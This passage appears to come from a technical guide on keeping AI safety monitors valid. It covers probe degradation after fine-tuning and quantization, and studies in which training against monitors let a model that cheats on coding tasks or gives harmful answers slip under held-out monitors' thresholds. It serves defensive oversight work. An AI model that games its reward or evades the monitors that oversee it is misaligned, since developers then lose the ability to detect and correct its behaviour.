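|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on the probe's task. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them. A small drop in AUC could also accompany a much larger drop in recall. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median drop in AUC was 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

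*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that standard probes on a third model lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals. Quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

The information a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, learned a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. The models were also fairly small, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning, even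 if the developer plans to use this repair.

Guard models and prompted monitors also need retesting after a model update, even though they don't read activations, because the updated model may write differently or misbehave in new ways.

### Training a model against its monitors

Developers can also use a monitor's score in training, by penalising the model when the score is high. They may keep another monitor out of training as an independent check. In experiments in 2026, training against one monitor sometimes degraded the held-out one, so this check can fail. This happened both when the researchers trained against a probe and held out prompted monitors, and when they did the reverse.

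The evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, on one type of coding task that rewarded cheating. The researchers did few runs of each kind, and the effect did not appear in all of them. The model rarely fooled the strongest prompted monitors, and training against those seemed to help most of the other monitors separate cheating from honest work. In some runs, a held-out monitor could still separate the two, but its scores for cheating had fallen, so a threshold set before training would miss more cheating.

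*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) reports a more encouraging result under different conditions. The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, against probes for harmfulness or dishonesty, and kept updating the probes during training. The models became less harmful or more honest, and new probes trained afterwards could still detect both properties. Their AUCs for harmfulness were 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they were 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

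This is good evidence that such training need not erase the information a probe uses, but it doesn't show that an existing probe will keep working. When the researchers left the harmfulness probes unchanged during training, the models continued to give harmful answers. With a single linear probe, the scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell until the harmful answers no longer crossed the threshold. A new probe could still tell the two groups apart, but training one requires labelled examples.

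The training was also short, at most 50 steps, and the main AUCs come from held-out examples of the same datasets used to train the probes. On a separate honesty benchmark, the AUC was 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so detection was poor throughout.

The two results are compatible because the coding experiments tested existing monitors and the probe study mainly tested new ones. After training against any monitor, a developer should retest all its monitors, including those kept out of training.

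### Events that should trigger revalidation

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the monitored model | Its activations and behaviour may change | Each probe's AUC and threshold on the updated model |
| The developer replaces the monitored model | Old probes generally won't fit, and text monitors may face a new style | New probes, and all monitors on the new model's transcripts |
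| The developer quantizes the monitored model | Large drops are rare but possible | A small test of each probe |
| Training uses a monitor's score | Other monitors may degrade too | Every monitor, with its old threshold |
| The product gains new tools, languages or users | Live traffic is no longer exchangeable with the calibration data | A labelled sample of the new traffic |
| The developer changes the monitor's instruction or the policy it enforces | The correct labels may change, and a fine-tuned monitor may ignore the new instruction | Old transcripts whose correct labels have changed |
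| The share of flagged traffic moves sharply | The threshold may have drifted, or harmful use may have changed | A sample of recent alarms |
| Someone finds a harmful conversation that the monitor missed | The monitor may miss every similar case | Similar conversations in stored traffic |
| A new type of attack appears | The test data contained no examples of it | Staged examples |
| Several months pass without any of these | Gradual changes may not have set off an alert | A new stratified sample |

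If the check shows that AUC and recall at the intended false positive rate have held up, setting a new threshold on recent traffic may be enough. If either has fallen, no threshold will restore the old performance, and the monitor needs repair or retraining. The developer should then retest it on examples not used in the repair.
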